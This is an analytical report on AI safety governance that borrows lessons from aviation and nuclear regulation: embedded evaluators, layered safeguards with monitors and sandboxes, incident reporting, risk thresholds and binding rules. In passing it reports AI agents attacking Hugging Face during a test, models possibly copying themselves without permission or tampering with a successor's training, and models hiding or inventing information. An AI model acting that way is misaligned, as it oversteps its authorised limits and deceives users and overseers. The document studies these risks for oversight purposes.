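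OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so a regulator who examined only finished models could not have prevented the attack. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument and adds that a model inside a company might also run copies of itself without permission or tamper with the training of its successor. Apollo thinks the risk depends as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place where staff use the model. Apollo is an outside evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the events of July support it.

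Without a number, approval would have to depend on conditions that an inspector can check. A regulator could require that a hired team has tried and failed to break out of the sandbox, that monitors cover every agent, and that someone on duty can cut off all the agents' access within minutes. These requirements would prevent a developer from going ahead without precautions that almost everyone considers necessary, though meeting them wouldn't prove that the risk is below one in a million a year.

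Governments have so far asked for much less. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. China requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, but the assessment mostly covers banned content.

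### Audits and the people who pay for them

ICAO audits governments rather than airlines. Since 1999 its auditors have checked whether countries have adequate aviation laws, enough trained inspectors and a working licensing system. ICAO can't punish a country for poor results, but other countries can. After Thailand did badly in a 2015 audit, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, ICAO published a warning, and the FAA downgraded the country's safety rating. Thailand then re-certified its international airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017.

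The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, has less influence over reactor safety. Its compulsory inspections check that nuclear material has not been diverted to weapons. Its safety experts review a plant only when the government invites them, and the government may ignore their advice.

These auditors check whether an organisation does what it claims to do and whether it would notice its own mistakes. They don't need to know the accident rate to do this. Outsiders can check the same things at an AI developer if they have enough access.

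In autumn 2026 developers began to admit "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside the company. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access close to that of an employee. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reported that six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly.

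Most other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest level need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, started at that level by reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

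Developers still choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic named Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Several evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the developer they evaluate. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding evaluators and no standard for what they may see or how they should report.

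Inspectors can stay independent even when the industry they inspect funds them. American nuclear operators pay fees that cover nearly all of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget, but they can't choose their inspectors or replace strict ones. AI developers could fund evaluators in the same way, through a levy that a public body collects and distributes.

In *Schellman CEO* (2026), an opinion article for Fortune, Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI audits, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm would probably benefit from stricter rules, but the question is fair. In aviation, national authorities inspect the airlines and ICAO audits the national authorities. For AI, evaluators could at least follow a common method. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims, and that evaluators try to verify or disprove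 them and report publicly on the results. Such reports would let outsiders compare evaluators' work.

### Layers, margins and the power to stop

In October 2026 a former OpenAI employee urged AI companies to adopt layered safeguards like those in aviation and nuclear power, according to the Japanese AFPBB News report *AIリスクに警鐘、航空業界や原子力発電所級の管理訴え オープンAI元社員* (2026). The nuclear version, called defence in depth, usually has five levels. At each level, designers assume the previous one has failed, even if they consider this very unlikely, so they can plan the levels without knowing the probability of failure. The AI column below shows one possible way to apply these levels to AI.

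| Purpose | Nuclear plant | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent faults | Cautious design and careful construction | Training that makes harmful behaviour rare |
| Catch faults early | Instruments that shut down the reactor | Monitors that halt an agent |
| Control an accident | Emergency cooling | A sandbox that holds against an attack from inside |
| Limit a severe accident | Equipment that protects the containment building | Cutting off networks and passwords |
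| Protect people outside | Evacuation and iodine tablets | Secure hospital computers, stocks of vaccine |

The developer controls the first four levels, but the last depends on governments, hospitals and other companies. That last level could save many lives in a blackout or a pandemic. It would help much less after a permanent loss of control, and not at all after extinction, so the first four levels would have to be stronger against those outcomes. The levels also have to fail independently, so a developer who uses one model for both the agent and its monitor has fewer independent levels than the table lists.

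Safety margins are harder to transfer because they need a scale. An airliner's structure generally has to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load engineers expect in service, but no one can say what 1.5 times a dangerous capability would be. Developers can still build in a margin by testing more often than they think necessary, or by applying safeguards one model generation before they expect to need them. Anthropic took the first approach in its 2023 policy, committing to repeat its tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, partly so that a model would not pass a threshold unnoticed between tests.

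Regulators in every sector have the authority to halt operations before they understand what is wrong. They can ground an aircraft type, close a reactor or cut off a water source. AI companies can do the same with a model. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

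That decision shows that a developer will sometimes forgo revenue for safety, but not that it will do so when a competitor is about to release something similar. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is understandable, since a pause by one company may only let a less careful one overtake it. But the promise is then weakest when several companies are racing, which is when outsiders would most want it kept. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company would listen to its researchers and slow down if necessary, according to a Czech report in Hospodářské noviny, *OpenAI se snaží mírnit obavy z umělé inteligence*. That promise gives nobody outside the company the power to make it slow down.

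A public authority could stop all the competitors at once. The European Commission has had such a power over general-purpose models since August 2026. Under the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a model, require the developer to reduce serious risks, and restrict the model's availability on the European market, withdraw it or recall it. But a recall cannot retrieve copies of published weights, and the Act doesn't give the Commission control over models that a company trains and uses only in California.

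### What works only while failures are small

At a conference in September 2026, Altman said that "some degree of accidents are unavoidable with new technology". He named the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air crashes, as models for AI, according to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026).

Copying aviation's safety institutions for AI would require more than publishing reports. The NTSB does not regulate anyone, so it can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises an airline. Lawyers may not use its reports as evidence in a suit for damages. Since 1976, pilots have also been able to report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA normally waives the penalty. These protections encourage people to report errors that nobody else would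 have noticed.

That same month, OpenAI introduced its own system for tracking, investigating and publishing incidents. According to Hospodářské noviny, it disclosed six earlier incidents, some involving models that hid information from users or made it up. The company promised to publish incidents even when it was unsure of their significance. This is a good rule because the significance of a precursor is often clear only after several similar ones.

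It is less clear whether staff feel safe to report problems. OpenAI later dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report reposted in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak to outsiders. If so, OpenAI will struggle to learn from mistakes in the way Altman recommended, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

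Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes compulsory incident reporting, modelled on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case" explaining why it poses no unacceptable threat. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in that case. Developers would have to report incidents to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering them. The agency could investigate the cause and require every relevant developer to correct its procedures.

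Ortega's definition spares regulators the difficult task of listing in advance everything that might go wrong. If a developer has claimed that its model can't help amateurs break into a power company, evidence that the model helped an amateur do so is an incident, even if no one loses power. But the proposal covers only models already in public use, so it would have missed the attack on Hugging Face. Ortega notes, however, that the same kind of document could in principle cover internal use.

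Reporting also can't warn of a catastrophe without recognisable precursors, as might happen if someone quietly used a model to make a pathogen.

ALARP needs evidence that a precaution has reduced the risk. British operators can refuse a precaution if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a regulator values preventing one death at £2 million and will demand precautions that cost up to ten times their benefit. A chemical site could halve a one-in-10,000 annual chance of an accident that kills 50 people. The benefit is

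50 × 0.00005 × £2 million = £5,000 a year

so the site would have to spend up to £50,000 a year. Engineers could support the calculation with records for valves and pumps.

Now suppose an AI developer could halve a one-in-a-million annual risk of extinction:

8.2 billion × 0.0000005 × £2 million = £8.2 billion a year

The ALARP rule, which requires risks to be kept "as low as reasonably practicable", would require a developer to spend up to £82 billion a year. But nobody can show that a precaution has removed a one-in-two-million chance of catastrophe, so the developer could argue that the benefit is zero. ALARP is more useful for individual safeguards. A developer can measure how many attacks get past a filter, and if a second filter would cheaply stop half of those, the developer has little excuse for leaving it out.

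Provisional limits depend on having time to improve them. WHO set its provisional guideline for arsenic at 10 micrograms per litre in 1993 and has kept it for decades, partly because arsenic's toxicity does not change. An AI threshold may be out of date after two or three model releases. It would need to be revised in response to releases as well as on set dates, with a strict rule that takes effect if a revision is late.

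Without such a rule, a provisional threshold can disappear. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened to Anthropic's threshold for cyberattacks. In an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic called the risk potentially serious but said that the exact threshold was not yet clear. It dropped the category in the February 2026 version, although it continued to test for the ability. Stelling and colleagues found other commitments that companies had weakened without a clear justification.

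Design stability would require AI developers to make slower or smaller changes. For example, a regulator might let a company give its agents access to more tools, or let them work for longer without supervision, but not both in the same release. Investigators could then tell more easily which change had caused a new kind of failure. Releasing the changes separately would take longer, and a company that did so alone could lose customers to faster competitors.

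### Which AI rules are binding

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. This voluntary, one-page document commits the companies to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that oversees the process. It sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. None of the four layers lets anyone outside a company stop a model. The text allows for the accord to be made law later, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

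| Arrangement | Binding? | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models | Yes | Barely, in force only since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Little, and it is unclear what counts as a violation |
| Illinois's audit law, SB 315 | Yes | Too recent to have a record |
| White House accord | No | Companies have begun to appoint evaluators |
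| Embedded evaluators | By contract only | First assessments under way |
| Companies' own safety policies | Mostly not | Yes, with mixed results |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy, and the state can fine a company that violates its own policy. This makes voluntary commitments partly enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to commit to less.

American courts might make some voluntary standards matter without a new law. Kierans and colleagues point out that judges decide negligence by what was reasonable, not only by what was common. In 1932 a court held a tugboat owner responsible for lost cargo because the tug had no working radio receiver, although most tugs had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo. A developer that ignored a widely recommended precaution could lose a case in the same way. But a court decides such a case only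 after someone has been harmed, and only if that person can sue.

### What does not carry over

Regulators can't use accident statistics to certify that a developer meets a limit on catastrophic AI risk, because the accident-free record they would need is far too long.

Correction after a catastrophe fails for the reasons given in the discussion of one-shot events, but many of the institutions in this comparison began that way. Behrens and Özcan note that the United States introduced safety rules for federally owned dams in 1978, after several dams had failed, including the Teton Dam in 1976. A government that waited for an AI disaster with a similar political effect might get good institutions afterwards if the disaster killed tens of people, but relying on this for larger disasters would be reckless.

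Like correction, compensation does not work for an AI catastrophe. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of American nuclear operators for an accident, but Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap limits what the industry pays, not how much harm an accident can do. They consider another part of nuclear liability more useful for AI, under which an operator that failed to secure its plant remains responsible for harm caused by an intruder. On the same principle, a developer that let thieves copy a dangerous model could be responsible for the resulting harm, which would give it a reason to invest in security before any theft.

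Each country can choose its own level of protection for drinking water because the consequences fall mostly on its own residents. French nuclear regulators use a limit for core damage ten times stricter than the American one, and the two can coexist, although fallout from Chernobyl crossed borders. An engineered pathogen or a loss of control over AI could kill people in every country. If one government accepts an extinction risk of one in 1,000 a year, a neighbour that insists on one in a billion still faces the larger risk.

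Aviation has a milder form of this problem. An aircraft that takes off in one country may crash in another, so ICAO sets minimum standards, and countries can set stricter ones. No international body has this role for frontier AI, but common minimum standards could begin with the companies.

### A common floor for company thresholds

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a risk level from the thresholds that companies had already published. The thresholds for cyberattacks are hard to compare. OpenAI's "High" level describes what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's describes the additional expected harm "at severe scale" that results. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google DeepMind's. Anthropic no longer has a cyber threshold.

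To translate them into one unit, Anterola and colleagues estimate how much extra damage a model would cause in a year. They calculate damage in much the same way as Barrett and colleagues, subtract what criminals would cause without AI, and then adjust for how people get access to the model:

expected harm under a release condition = s × expected harm with public access

where s is 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers, less than 1 for a model restricted to trusted customers, and possibly more than 1 for published weights. Suppose that s is 0.2 for trusted customers and 3 for published weights. A model that would add $5 billion of damage with ordinary public access would then add $1 billion or $15 billion. Under a floor of $2 billion, the developer could offer it to trusted customers but would need stronger safeguards for anything wider.

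This is a useful way to show that a threshold should depend on the type of release as well as the model. The numbers are much weaker than the structure, and Anterola and colleagues describe their values, including s, as illustrations that better evidence should replace. They estimate worldwide cybercrime damage at $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased this damage by 1% would therefore add between $1 billion and $10 billion, which could be on either side of a $2 billion floor.

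They don't give a number where the evidence is too thin. For biological weapons, they use the method to identify which data are missing. For AI that automates AI research, they would measure the normal rate of AI progress instead of estimating harm, and set the floor at a clear break from that trend. They say this would cover the language of all three companies. Auditors could check it with public data, but a model that became dangerous while progress continued at its usual rate would not cross the floor.

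Companies could adopt the floors now and let outsiders compare their results. Anterola and colleagues accept that enforcement would have to wait for an oversight body that can audit developers and impose consequences. The method only converts the companies' thresholds into billions of dollars of extra crime, so someone would also have to decide how much is too much.

### Borrowed language and official discretion

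Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, would distrust much of this. They argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and safety groups have taken terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" from engineering and emptied them of their meaning. In their view, talk of an arms race with China and of speculative existential risks helps developers get AI that would fail the established tests into military and critical systems.

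Khlaaf and Myers West base their alternative on the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should only estimate the risk, and society should decide how much to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about one death per 10,000 people a year, which is also the most that HSE would normally tolerate for members of the public. Khlaaf and Myers West want military AI to meet existing standards of this kind.

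Using a sector's vocabulary proves nothing. A British safety case goes to a regulator who can reject it. A document that a company writes, reviews and accepts by itself may be useful, but it lacks the force of a safety case because no regulator can reject it. Most of the company commitments of 2025 and 2026 have this defect. Existing sector standards also work for AI with a defined job. If software helps to fly an airliner, it should meet aviation's standard, and a manufacturer that can't show that it does should leave the software out.

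Regulators have no established threshold to enforce for a catastrophe caused by a general-purpose model, and a new number would face the measurement problems already described. Outside control is still possible, and the case for it doesn't depend on settling the dispute over existential risk. A company with a financial interest should not decide alone how much of a real risk everyone must bear, and an independent regulator is also better placed to say if the risk is exaggerated.

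Supporters of numerical risk levels could object that, without them, officials or executives decide what is safe enough. Stelling and colleagues found a lot of evidence for this concern. Most of the 12 policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and they often don't make clear who has the final say. Several companies measure risk relative to competitors, so they could all lower their standards together.

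Regulators in the older sectors also have to use discretion. The NRC combines its probabilities with engineering judgement, and the FAA judges evacuation equipment without a numerical limit. It matters who exercises this discretion and whether others can challenge it. A regulator can publish its reasons, answer to a court and state in advance which findings would make it refuse approval. A company that sets its own numerical limit is still using discretion, since it can choose a generous limit and estimate its risk favourably.

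Relying on a regulator's judgement requires a regulator that is competent and independent, which even aviation has not always had. The FAA delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, partly because they knew the aircraft better than the FAA's staff did. The gap in expertise is probably wider in AI, where the developers employ many of the people who understand the newest models. Governments would have to pay enough to recruit some of these people before they could rely on regulators' judgement instead of the companies'.
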